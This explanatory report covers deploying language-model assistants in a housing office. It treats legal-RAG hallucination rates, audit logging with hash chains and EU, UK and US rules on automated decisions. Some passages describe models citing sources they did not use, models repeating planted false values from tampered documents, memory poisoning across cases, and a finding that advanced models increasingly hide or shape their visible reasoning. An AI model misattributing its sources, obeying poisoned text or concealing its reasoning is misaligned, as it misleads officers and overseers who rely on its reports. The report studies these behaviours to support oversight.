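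The same team then tested six of the systems on 142 questions written by a legal expert. GPT-5 with keyword search, which had produced the 8% figure on the civil code, made an unsupported claim in 34% of its answers to the expert's questions about the same code. Questions with a false premise were often the hardest. One from the original set asked how the GDPR requires companies to file their assessments in a public registry, but the GDPR has no such requirement. A housing officer who asks how to apply a rule that doesn't exist may likewise get an answer that assumes it does.

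The Canadian benchmark contains 532 questions based on real cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the questions, and law students and a paralegal wrote the reference answers. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 8% to 29% of the claims in the generated answers were hallucinated. These are shares of claims, so they aren't comparable with the 8% to 48% of answers above.

The 29% is the share of the worst system's claims that the retrieved documents did not support. Some of those claims were reasonable conclusions or paraphrases, so the researchers examined two samples of 25. Real hallucinations made up 58% of the unsupported claims in one sample and about 40% in the other. The 8% appears to come from multiplying 40% by the lowest share of unsupported claims, 20%. With a sample of 25, the 40% has a margin of error of almost 20 percentage points, so the 8% lower bound could plausibly be anywhere from about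 4% to 12%.

### Was the search or the model at fault?

In the 2024 study, the causes of hallucinated answers differed by product. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers and reasoning errors to 28%. For Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, the figures were 20% and 61%. Westlaw's tool often retrieved a relevant case but misreported it, in several instances stating the opposite of what the court had decided. Magesh and colleagues could see which documents each tool had retrieved but not exactly what text reached the model, so their attributions of cause are informed judgements.

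The Canadian study allows a cleaner comparison because it also tested the models with only the right documents to draw on. The share of claims that matched the expert's answer rose from 42–49% to 58–63%, but the share that the documents supported rose by only two to five points, to between 75% and 80%. Poor searching therefore accounted for much of the disagreement with the experts, but the models went beyond their sources at nearly the same rate even with the right documents. A better search engine should give an office more relevant answers, but with almost as many unsupported claims.

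Das and colleagues conclude that models misinterpret relevant passages more often than they draw on irrelevant ones. With keyword search on the GDPR, 41% to 49% of all claims were "incorrect" but had support in a relevant passage, compared with about 2% that had support in an irrelevant one. However, they counted any claim that the reference answer did not support as incorrect, even if it was accurate. The result is compatible with frequent misreading, but much of it may reflect accurate extra detail.

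### A citation added to a claim already formed

A model can produce a claim from its training and then attach a passage that seems to fit. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization. It defines a citation as correct if the passage supports the claim, and faithful only if the passage also helped cause the claim. A model asked for the capital of Germany could produce "Berlin" without using any document and then cite one that names Berlin. The citation would look the same if the model had used the document. Systems that add citations in a separate step after writing the answer can't show where a claim came from.

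To test for this, Wallat and colleagues took short phrases from a model's answers, pasted them into other passages and asked the questions again. The model, Command R+, cited the altered passage in up to 57% of cases. Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and checked how often it would have cited the passage anyway. On three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, 9% to 15% of citations moved to the altered passage, compared with 3% on web pages. In one example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, it cited that summary instead. Three versions of the model that other developers had trained with rewards for correct answers did no better.

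Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested the origin of claims more directly by replacing a date or number throughout the retrieved passages with a false one and asking the question again. If the model still gave the original value, it had not taken it from the passages. This happened with 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could classify, depending on the model. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of these claims carried a citation, about the same share as claims that did come from the passages. Software that checks whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at telling the two kinds apart. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the rates may not carry over to the best commercial models.

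An officer who checks sources can confirm that an answer matches the cited paragraph, but not that the assistant worked from the rulebook. If the answer and paragraph 14 both say three months, the answer is right about paragraph 14, wherever the model got the figure. If the city then cuts the limit to two months, the model may still answer "three" and cite the amended paragraph, and the officer will catch the error only if she opens that paragraph.

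The citation is also weak evidence that she has seen everything relevant. A passage that the model chose to support a claim it had already written is unlikely to contain the limits of that claim. So she should also read the surrounding paragraphs, which the software can display.

### Outdated, conflicting and hostile documents

Deleting old documents does not get rid of old rules, because newer documents quote them. Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with a legal test that the US Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It cited a real case that no court had overturned, but that case described the older decision behind the test. Hiding outdated sources can make things worse. Magesh and colleagues found Westlaw's tool repeating points from overruled cases without citing them, which made the claims most likely to be false the hardest to check. The software may have suppressed citations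 to such cases.

When documents conflict, their text often doesn't show which one prevails. Westlaw's tool reported that Nebraska's supreme court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which no state court can do. The housing office can reduce such errors by recording each document's rank as well as its date, so that the assistant follows the rulebook over a circular. If two passages of equal rank disagree, the assistant should show both and refer the officer to a supervisor.

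Models tend to repeat what is in a retrieved document, which helps an office when the rulebook has changed since the model's training but harms it when someone has tampered with the text. In the tests by Abbas and colleagues, the models repeated the planted false value in at least 84% of the cases that the researchers could classify. The 14-billion-parameter model gave both values and flagged the source as apparently wrong in about a quarter of all cases, but the smaller models almost never did.

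Control over who can add or change documents therefore matters more than the model's judgement. Only named staff should be able to edit the rulebook in the corpus. Letters in case files come from landlords, tenants and others, so the software should keep them out of searches for rules. Otherwise, a search could return a landlord's account of the law as a cited passage. If an assistant saves notes for later use, a false note from one case can also resurface in another, which Mishra and colleagues call memory poisoning.

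### What the office can promise

Ordinary code can check that a cited paragraph exists, that it belongs to the edition in force, and that any quoted words appear in it exactly. Faria and colleagues' system makes a similar check and removes claims that fail it. An officer can then judge whether the paragraph supports the answer. These checks catch invented rules and many misreadings, which is a large improvement on a model that answers without sources.

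Finding what the search missed takes much longer, because it means doing the research again. Experts took more than an hour per question to judge the retrieved documents, compared with two to three hours to write a batch of eight reference answers. Zhao and colleagues had expected the judging to be faster than the writing. The experts were reading long court decisions from several systems, and a housing officer with a short rulebook would be much quicker. Even so, the office can promise only that each answer points to a real paragraph in a dated edition, and another paragraph could still change the result.

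## What should be logged, and what can a log prove?

Suppose the officer follows the assistant's advice and backdates the tenant's support by three months. In March the office learns that the tenant's daughter could have claimed on time, and it asks for the money back. The tenant complains that the office approved the award. A supervisor has to find out what the officer asked in November, what the assistant answered, and why paragraph 15 never came up. The officer has handled hundreds of cases since and is unlikely to remember.

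### One record, field by field

The supervisor could settle most of this with a record like the one below.

| Field | The housing office's record for 12 November |
|---|---|
| Case and record number | Case RS-4471, record 20318 |
| User and role | Staff number 27, rent-support officer |
| Request | 10:42:07. "Can we backdate support if the tenant was in hospital when the deadline passed?" |
| Instructions | System prompt, version 9 |
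| Model | The supplier's version of 3 September, with its settings |
| Corpus | Rulebook edition in force from 1 April, search index built on 2 April |
| Passages retrieved | Paragraphs 14, 9, 31 and 12 went to the model. Paragraph 15 ranked 23rd, below the cut-off. |
| Guardrail actions | The request passed the topic check. The answer passed the check that paragraph 14 exists in this edition. |
| Output | 10:42:15. "Yes, by up to three months (paragraph 14)." |
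| What the officer saw | The full answer, with paragraph 14 beside it |
| What the officer did | 10:42:40, copied the answer into the case notes without edits. 10:44:02, opened the case file. |
| Decision | 10:51:30. Backdate by three months. Reason: "In hospital at deadline, para 14." |

Without the row on retrieved passages, the supervisor couldn't tell whether the search had missed the exception in paragraph 15 or the model had failed to use it.

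Version numbers in a log help only if the office keeps the versions they refer to. If somebody saves version 10 of the system prompt over version 9, an entry that cites version 9 can no longer be used to look up the prompt's text. The log needs separate rows for the model's output and what the officer saw, because a guardrail may replace an answer and a small screen may cut off its last lines.

The last two rows are the easiest to lose, since officers usually enter decisions in a separate system from the assistant's. Both systems should store the same case number, and their clocks must agree. If the payments system ran ten minutes slow, the log would show the officer deciding before she had opened the file.

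### Reconstruction and replay

Reconstructing an event means using records to work out what happened. Replaying it means sending the same request, instructions and passages through the model again to see what it produces. The supervisor can reconstruct the November exchange because the record contains the answer, but to replay it she would also need the model used in November.

An office that rents a model often can't go back to an earlier version, because suppliers retire old versions and some change a model without changing its name. *Towards Democratized Academic LLM Hosting* (Ahmed, Deb and colleagues, 2026) reports that this was a concern for research at a workshop of Dutch universities and their partners. When a supplier changes or withdraws a model during a project, researchers may have to repeat their experiments, and their results become harder for others to reproduce.

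Even an unchanged model may give a different answer the second time, because the software usually picks each token partly at random. Setting the randomness to zero helps but doesn't always give identical text. Suppliers process many customers' requests together, which can cause tiny rounding differences that change which of two almost equally likely tokens the software picks.

So a replay shows only how today's system answers, and a different result doesn't show that the log is false. The supervisor could still use replays to learn whether the current model applies the exception when it has the text, by running the question fifty times with paragraph 15 added to the prompt.

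An institution that needs replay can run an open-weight model on its own computers and keep a copy of it. This doesn't require a data centre. Ahmed and colleagues describe Nebula, a platform at VU Amsterdam that runs several open models on two graphics processors and has served up to about 35 people at once. But the university has to supply the staff, security and maintenance itself. For the housing office, storing the full answer is much cheaper and is enough to settle most complaints.

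### Detecting a changed entry

A log is weak evidence if the people it might embarrass can edit it. Append-only storage lets software add entries but not change or delete them, so a correction becomes a new entry that refers to the old one. However, an administrator with enough access may be able to switch this protection off and alter entries. A hash chain makes it possible to detect those alterations.

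A hash is a short code that software calculates from a text, so that changing the text changes the code. In a chain, the software calculates each entry's code from the entry and the previous code. In a toy version, the software starts with the code 10. For each new entry, it multiplies the previous code by 7, adds the number in the entry, and keeps the last two digits.

Suppose the assistant had wrongly answered "six months" and the officer had backdated support by six months.

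| Entry | Calculation | Stored code |
|---|---|---|
| Passage retrieved: paragraph 14 | 7 × 10 + 14 = 84 | 84 |
| Answer: 6 months | 7 × 84 + 6 = 594 | 94 |
| Decision: 6 months | 7 × 94 + 6 = 664 | 64 |

Someone later changes the answer to "3 months" to make the mistake look like the officer's. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 7 × 84 + 3 = 591, which gives the code 91, but the log has 94. If the forger also replaces 94 with 91, the next entry's code no longer matches, because 7 × 91 + 6 = 643 gives 43 instead of 64. To hide the change, the forger would have to recalculate every later code.

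Different entries will often share a two-digit code by chance. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code.

Someone with full control of the log can easily recalculate the codes, since a computer can redo a million entries in seconds. The office should therefore send the latest code every day to somebody outside its control, such as the city's auditor. If the auditor holds 64 and a rewritten chain ends in 43, the mismatch shows that the log was altered. The auditor's copy also exposes the deletion of the newest entries, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain. A chain cannot show that the software failed to record an event, or that an entry was false from the start.

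### A proposed audit trail

The design Ojewale and colleagues published in January 2026 uses this kind of chain and has three layers. In the capture layer, small programs called emitters report events from the software an institution already uses. The storage layer adds each event to the chain with a timestamp and the identifiers of the model, dataset and deployment. The third layer gives auditors tools to check the chain, pick out the events for one deployment, and compare two versions of that deployment.

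The main difference from an ordinary technical log is that the same chain also records people's decisions about the system. When a manager approves a new version or waives a test, the chain records who did so, why, and under what limits. An institution can then require an approval before every launch and have software look for launches without one. In the housing office, the chain would show who approved version 9 of the system prompt.

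The researchers return to their two invented cases to show how the trail would help. The bank could look up the versions, settings and approvals behind the unsuitable mortgage advice in one place, but it would still need other logs and staff interviews to learn why this customer got that advice. The health system could see when anyone had changed the visit-note templates, whether clinicians had to review the drafts, and when staff had last checked the notes for completeness. It would still have to read patients' charts to find out whether the drafts had delayed anyone's follow-up.

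The researchers built a small open-source Python library that can record training runs, datasets, and requests to a running model. It also has a command for entering approvals and waivers. The library writes events to a text file chained with SHA-256, and a checking function reports the first entry that doesn't match. It has no encryption or access control, which the researchers left out of scope.

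The library's ready-made part for live requests stores hashes of the request and response and, optionally, a short preview. An investigator can use a hash to confirm that a saved text is the original, but can't use it to recover a text that nobody saved. None of the ready-made parts records how much a clinician edited a draft, although that was one of the main questions in the hospital case. A hospital would have to log this itself with the library's general-purpose logger.

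Ojewale and colleagues conclude that such a trail can be practical with little change to existing software. The library supports this as far as the programming goes, but they report no test in an institution. They call for field experiments on whether having a trail changes how people behave.

### What European law requires

Under Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, systems classed as high-risk must be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the Act's text as amended to 30 July 2026.

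The article gives a detailed list of fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified it. aai-institute's *Record keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data other systems should record. Such a system could perhaps comply with a much less detailed record than the housing office's.

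Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs it controls. Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions that must keep governance records under EU financial services law must keep the logs with those records.

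The words "under their control" matter for an office that buys its assistant, because the office may have almost nothing to keep if the log is on the supplier's servers and the contract gives the office no access. Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to explain, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. The office should ask for this explanation before it signs the contract.

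None of these duties applies yet. The July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and to 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for benefits, while Annex I covers products such as medical devices. A tool that judged whether a tenant qualifies for rent support would probably be high-risk, but one that only answers questions about the rulebook might not be.

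Six months is also a minimum. That would cover a complaint in March about an answer from the previous November, but if tenants have a year to appeal, the office could delete the record before a tenant appeals. The retention period should at least match the longest deadline for challenging a decision.

### Privacy and public requests

A log detailed enough to settle a complaint is also a new collection of sensitive information. The record above shows that a tenant was in hospital and how quickly officer 27 works. If the software copied passages from sealed case files into the log, anyone with access to the log could read them, including people who aren't allowed to open the files. Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping raw text to a minimum, redacting what remains, and recording who looks at the log. They also warn against using logs as an excuse to surveil workers.

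Data protection law may require the office to delete old records, which conflicts with append-only storage because removing an entry breaks the chain. The office can avoid this by keeping the text in a separate store and putting only its hash in the chain. When the retention period ends, the office deletes the text, and an auditor can still check the chain. The software should add a random string to short texts before hashing them, and delete the string along with the text. Otherwise, someone could guess a phrase such as "in hospital", hash it, and see whether the hashes match.

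In the United States, members of the public can also request government chat logs under public-records laws. Two public broadcasters requested two years of ChatGPT logs from nearly a dozen cities in Washington state. Most of the logs they received showed mundane uses, such as debugging code or making an email sound friendlier, according to OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025). The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026) reports that the logs also led to an allegation of bid-rigging and showed that half of a mayor's letter seeking state funds came word for word from ChatGPT.

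Other public bodies have refused. The federal housing department invoked the deliberative process privilege, which protects internal discussion before a decision. Colorado Springs made a similar argument for withholding its mayor's chats. By September 2026, no court had published a ruling on whether public-records laws cover officials' conversations with chatbots. An American housing office should therefore assume that some of its log could become public, and keep tenants' details in separate fields that are easy to redact.

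Records are hard to find if staff use personal accounts. The *San Jose Generative AI Guidelines* tell city staff to create an account just for city work and to report each use of generative AI on a form. The separate account keeps public records apart from private ones. The form is less dependable because employees can forget to fill it in.

### The Kingsland transcripts

Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000 people, shows how far chat records can test a claim of human review. In 2026, for his Transformer article *Rewrite this as a new ordinance*, the journalist Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 requests to over 120 local governments for chatbot sessions used in writing laws. Some refused, many were still searching when he published, and a handful sent screenshots. Kingsland's city manager, Lee Spell, sent the entire history of his free ChatGPT account, 1,974 sessions from November 2023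 to September 2026.

Spell told Hsieh that every ordinance gets human review. In October 2025, he asked ChatGPT for a draft on backflow, which is water running the wrong way through pipes, and it produced one with an offer to turn it into a full ordinance. *Vers des municipalités pilotées à l'IA ?* (Guillaud, 2026) reports that he replied "yes" 40 seconds later. He also replied "yes" to offers of a fee resolution and a staff guide, and the session lasted about three minutes. The city approved the package almost unchanged two weeks later. According to Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026), the water superintendent told Hsieh that the package's $25 annual fee should have been a one-time charge.

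Spell drafted an ordinance on data centres by pasting another county's proposed rules into ChatGPT and asking it to rewrite them. The council passed the ordinance 3–0 in March 2026. The ordinance restricted large data centres to light and "heavy industrial" zones, but Kingsland has no heavy industrial zone. ChatGPT wrote an anti-discrimination policy from one prompt, and the policy passed four days later with only the contact details changed, according to the AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026).

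The short sessions don't establish that oversight failed, although the institute treats them as evidence that it did. The backflow package took three minutes to produce, but anyone could have read it during the following two weeks. An unchanged text doesn't contradict Spell either, since he also said that the city uses a draft as written when it needs no editing.

The mistakes are better evidence. Anyone who compared the data-centre ordinance with the city's zoning code could have noticed the missing zone, and the water superintendent recognised the wrong fee. If people reviewed these texts, they missed errors that a careful local reader should have caught. This finding is serious, but it doesn't prove that nobody read them.

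To test Spell's claim directly, Hsieh would have needed to know who opened each draft, what they changed and who signed it off. An export from one person's ChatGPT account can't contain this. Nothing suggests that Spell deleted any sessions, but the export also has no hash chain, so Hsieh could not have used it to rule that out.

The transcripts are much stronger evidence of where the wording came from. By comparing Spell's prompts with the adopted texts, Hsieh could identify provisions that no official had asked for. When Hsieh asked about some terms in another resolution, Spell answered, according to Guillaud, that one would have to ask GPT where they came from.

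### Attention and reasons

Ojewale and colleagues point out that an audit trail can establish the order of events but not that one caused another. The housing officer opened the case file at 10:44 and entered her decision at 10:51, but the log can't establish whether she spent those seven minutes thinking about the tenant's circumstances or talking on the phone.

Logged times are more useful for showing that an officer didn't read a file carefully than for showing that she did. If she approves a 60-page file five seconds after opening it, the office can be sure she didn't read it. Seven minutes between opening and approval proves very little, and officers who know that someone checks the times can leave files open. The office can learn more about the assistant's influence from edit and override rates over many cases, though these also need careful interpretation.

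The reason for the model's answer is even harder to recover. The record lists the passages the model received, but a model can cite a passage that played no part in its answer. Asking the model months later to explain its answer doesn't help much, because it has no memory of the earlier calculation and will write a new explanation that may sound plausible even if it is false.

Many recent models write out reasoning before they answer, and an office can log it if the supplier provides it. The reasoning may show an obvious slip, such as a misread date, but it may also leave out factors that affected the answer. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems with no visible reasoning, and that they have become better at following instructions to control what their reasoning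 reveals.

The supervisor can still tell the tenant that the search didn't return paragraph 15, that the officer's screen showed only paragraph 14, and that the office has since linked the two. She can't say whether the officer would have asked about a relative if both paragraphs had been on the screen.

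## When does a model's output become a decision?

The log of the backdating case lists officer 27 as the person who decided. It also shows that she copied the assistant's answer into the case notes 25 seconds after it appeared, and that her stated reason cited the same paragraph as the answer. The tenant could fairly ask whether the officer or the assistant had decided.

Formal authority belongs to the person the rules name as the decision-maker, who in the housing office is always an officer, while effective authority belongs to whoever's judgement settles the outcome. The same person usually has both, but not when the named person approves a result that someone else, or a piece of software, has already settled. A manager who signs forty letters drafted by her staff has formal authority over all forty, but perhaps effective authority only over the two she sent back.

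A thought experiment can help show whether the model or the officer has effective authority over a decision. Suppose the model produces a different output for the same tenant's file, or the output stays the same but another competent officer handles the case. If the result changes with the output and hardly ever with the officer, most of the effective authority has passed to the model, regardless of who signs the decision. This can happen even if every officer is free to disagree, because an officer also needs some reason to think the output is wrong.

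### From finding a document to taking action

Another tenant claims rent support five weeks late. Page 41 of her 60-page file is a hospital letter showing that she was an inpatient on deadline day. Nobody else had authority to claim for her, so the office can backdate her support. The model misses the letter. The table shows what could follow if the office used the model in each of six ways, only the first two of which are within its assistant's scope.

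| Use of the model | What happens in this case | Who could still change the result | On what information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a document | A search of the file for reasons for the late claim returns the claim form and two other letters. | The officer | The search results, and the rest of the file if she keeps looking |
| Summarising evidence | The summary reads "Claimed five weeks late. No reason on file." | The officer | The summary, unless she opens the file and reaches page 41 |
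| Scoring or ranking | The claim scores 22 out of 100 for likely success and goes to the bottom of the queue. | The officer, if she gets that far down | A number, and whatever she reads to check it |
| Recommending | The screen shows "Refuse backdating", with a short reason. | The officer | The recommendation and its reason, which repeats the mistake |
| Setting a default | A refusal goes out on Friday unless an officer stops it. | The officer, until Friday | Whatever she looks at before then, possibly nothing |
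| Acting | The software records the refusal and sends the letter. | Nobody beforehand; the tenant can appeal afterwards | The tenant's own knowledge that she was in hospital |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) draws some of the same distinctions, separating prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. It leaves out the earlier steps of searching and summarising, which make up most of the housing assistant's work.

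Each successive row of the table leaves a person less to do before the outcome takes effect, but the model's influence doesn't always grow in the same order. If officers reject a third of the recommendations they see but accept every summary, the summaries have more influence on tenants. A ranking can settle cases without anyone agreeing with it, since an office that only has time for the top 50 claims each week never considers the others.

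Letting a model's recommendation take effect by default, unless someone intervenes, is a bigger step than it looks. If the officer is off sick when the model recommends refusing a tenant, the tenant would wait without a default, but with one she is refused because nobody acted.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million over software that automatically deactivated drivers' accounts. According to *Automated decisions*, by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in deactivations for suspected fraud and low customer ratings. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reported that Uber would appeal and that the company said its policies included human reviews. A policy of review doesn't show that anyone reviewed a particular account before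 the software blocked it, so a dispute like this depends heavily on records.

### How a summary can settle a case

A summary can settle a case, even though few people would call it a decision. An officer who relies on a summary knows only what it contains, so leaving out one fact can determine the outcome. The late claimant's officer might apply paragraph 14 perfectly and still refuse to backdate the support, because as far as she knows there was no reason for the delay. Any other careful officer with the same summary would also refuse, and all of them would have agreed if the summary had mentioned the hospital.

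A summary that omits a fact decides the case only if that fact would have changed the result and the officer has no other way of learning it. If the tenant had telephoned that morning to explain about the hospital, the omission would have done no harm. A summary *can* therefore decide a case, but we can't tell from this argument how often that happens. Lawyers have raised the same concern about British tools that summarise asylum interviews.

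Omissions are also harder to notice than false statements. Shah and colleagues at Stanford counted hallucinations and inaccuracies, which are both errors in what a summary states. "No reason on file" would count as an inaccuracy because page 41 contradicts it. If the summary had read only "Claimed five weeks late", it would have been true, but the officer would probably still have refused.

A clerk who prepares a file for an official sometimes has effective authority over the decision, which is why a good official asks the clerk questions and learns whose notes to trust. This partly answers the objection that the argument proves too much, since nobody says that the clerk decides whenever a note leaves something out. An official can question a model too, though its answer may repeat the omission. A model's omissions can also affect more files than one clerk's, because a model that tends to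 overlook scanned letters will do so in every file in the office.

### Must the officer read the whole file?

An obvious safeguard is to require officials to read the whole file and use the summary only as a guide. If the officer reads all 60 pages carefully, she finds the letter, and its omission from the summary doesn't decide the case. The rule also makes her clearly responsible and gives the tenant a simple ground for complaint if she breaks it.

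The difficulty is time. Suppose a file takes half an hour to read, a summary takes two minutes, and each officer has 20 cases a day. Reading every file would take ten hours, and reading the summaries would take 40 minutes. The office probably introduced summaries because officers didn't have ten hours. If it now requires officers to read the full files too, it has to give each of them fewer cases or expect them to break the rule quietly. Even an officer who follows the rule will read page 41 after reading in the summary that there is no reason on file, and experiments on reviewers suggest that this can affect what people notice.

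The fair comparison, though, is with officers who had too many files and skimmed them before the assistant arrived. Some of them would have missed page 41 too. The summaries may even reduce the number of missed letters. That would be a good reason to use them, but it wouldn't return effective authority to the officer.

A narrower duty is more realistic. The office could list the few facts on which entitlement depends, including any reason for a late claim, and require the officer to look for each one in the file itself. She would then search for a reason even though the summary gave none. She would still depend on the summary for any unusual circumstance not on the list, unless she happened to notice it in the file.

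### The European test

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions about people "based solely on automated processing". *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a French law of 1978, under which court decisions that involved assessing someone's behaviour could not rest on automated processing alone.

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only if there is a decision, if it rests solely on automated processing, and if it has a legal effect on the person or affects them to a similar degree. An institution may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. Stricter conditions apply to health data.

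Rijo reports that data protection authorities wrote in their 2017 guidelines that human involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review". Under those guidelines, a decision can still count as "solely" automated if an office merely has someone sign each result.

The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the EU's highest court, the CJEU. Lawyers usually call it SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency for the data it held on her. SCHUFA gave her her score and a rough explanation of how it calculated scores, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It also said that its business partners made the actual decisions.

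The CJEU held that producing a credit score could itself be a decision. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused consumers' loan applications in almost all cases when the score was insufficient. The CJEU reasoned that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, the score itself significantly affects the applicant. Because software had produced the score, the decision was automated, even though a bank made the final choice about the loan.

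The judges also worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the bank generally couldn't. They therefore declined to treat the score as a mere "preparatory act".

It's uncertain how far this reasoning extends to a summary. A summary is also preparatory, and the court interpreted "decision" broadly. But the ruling concerned a calculated probability that one company passed to another. The housing office holds both the file and the log, so the gap in protection is smaller, though the office may still be unable to explain why the model left out page 41.

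"Almost all cases" is also a less clear standard than it sounds, because officers who follow 98% of summaries may or may not have given up their effective authority. They have if they never check the summaries, but not if they check them all and find them accurate.

### The British test

In the UK, the rules for a decision still depend on whether a human was involved, but the rules themselves have changed. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". An organisation may generally make such decisions, even significant ones, provided it tells the people affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

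The rules are stricter for health data. A significant decision based even partly on it can't be solely automated unless the person explicitly consents or there is a substantial public interest. If the justification is public interest, the decision must also be necessary for a contract or have a basis in law. A housing office can easily overlook this because rent support doesn't look like a medical matter, but the file may include a hospital letter.

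The Act doesn't define meaningful involvement, although ministers can make regulations on the subject. The fullest official account is a draft by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), updated on 31 March 2026, the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
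- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors on which the decision was based.

The draft applies these criteria to every decision about a person, so occasional spot checks are not enough. If the housing office sent refusals automatically and an officer checked one in ten, the other nine would be solely automated decisions. The right to appeal does not change this classification. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement during a decision from human intervention, which a person can request afterwards.

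The rules do not cover software that merely applies a simple rule set by a person, because the draft treats that person as having made the decision. This exception probably includes software that marks a claim as late because it arrived after the deadline. It does not include software that assesses whether the tenant had a good reason for the delay, because that requires evaluating her circumstances.

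In one of the draft's examples, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and a manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. But the manager looked at the attendance data, whereas an officer who reads only a summary sees the model's account of the data. The example therefore applies much better to an officer who also opens the file.

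The ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions is not yet final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still lists the guidance as "forthcoming". A statutory code of practice is due to follow. Arnold & Porter expects the code to carry more weight than the guidance, since courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases (*The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice*, 2026).

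How an institution describes its tool is poor evidence of who makes the decision. Between March 2025 and January 2026, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) spoke to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment tools. According to the law firm Covington's blog Inside Privacy, many employers described their tools as decision support, but the ICO's evidence suggested there was often no meaningful human involvement.

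The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's costs and benefits, notes that many organisations label their systems "decision support" and infers that solely automated decisions are rare. It also cites a survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and 67% reported significant checking. The recruitment findings, published the same day as the draft guidance, cast doubt on that inference because employers used the same label for tools that were in practice making decisions.

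### The American test and the AI Act

In the United States, Memorandum M-25-21 governs federal agencies' use of AI. The White House (2025) announced it in April 2025. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum, as the science-policy group FAS notes. Agencies must identify which of their AI uses are "high-impact", according to Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*.

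Under the definition quoted in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, AI is high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal or similarly serious effect. This expressly includes effects on a person's access to housing. The definition has no exception for human involvement, so an officer's signature doesn't remove a tool from the category. Because the wording is "a principal basis" rather than "the principal basis", an output may qualify even when the decision also rests on other evidence, which makes this the easiest of these tests to apply to a summary.

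Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign that oversight to competent people. Like the Act's logging duties, these requirements do not apply yet. Article 14 contains no test of whether an output was a decision.

Under Article 6(3) of the Act, a system in one of the listed areas can fall outside the high-risk category if it only performs a preparatory task and doesn't profile people. A supplier might well describe a summariser that way, even if officers relied on it as heavily as banks relied on SCHUFA's scores.

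Article 14 requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They argue that the duty is misplaced, or at least incomplete, because it falls on the provider, while over-reliance happens in the deployer's office and depends partly on how that office organises its work.

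They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because showing that a reviewer was biased often requires knowing the right answer. That is a serious obstacle for judgements such as whether a job applicant is promising, but less of one for rent support, where a supervisor can open page 41 and see that the refusal was wrong.

### One late claim under four tests

Suppose the summary gives no reason for the late claim. The officer either refuses on the summary alone or first searches the file for a reason. The table below places the office in an EU country, then in Britain, then in an American federal agency.

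| Test | She refuses on the summary alone | She searches the file before deciding |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 and SCHUFA | Arguable. Her review may be a token one, or the summary itself may count as the decision if officers draw strongly on such summaries. | Probably not solely automated |
| UK Articles 22A–22D | Arguable. She had the power to decide otherwise, but the draft guidance also expects her to consider the underlying data. | Meaningful involvement, if she has the training and is free to disagree |
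| US M-25-21 | The use is probably high-impact, because the summary is a principal basis for refusals. | The use may still be high-impact if summaries remain a main source for decisions. |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | If the system is high-risk, the oversight duties apply. | The same duties apply. |
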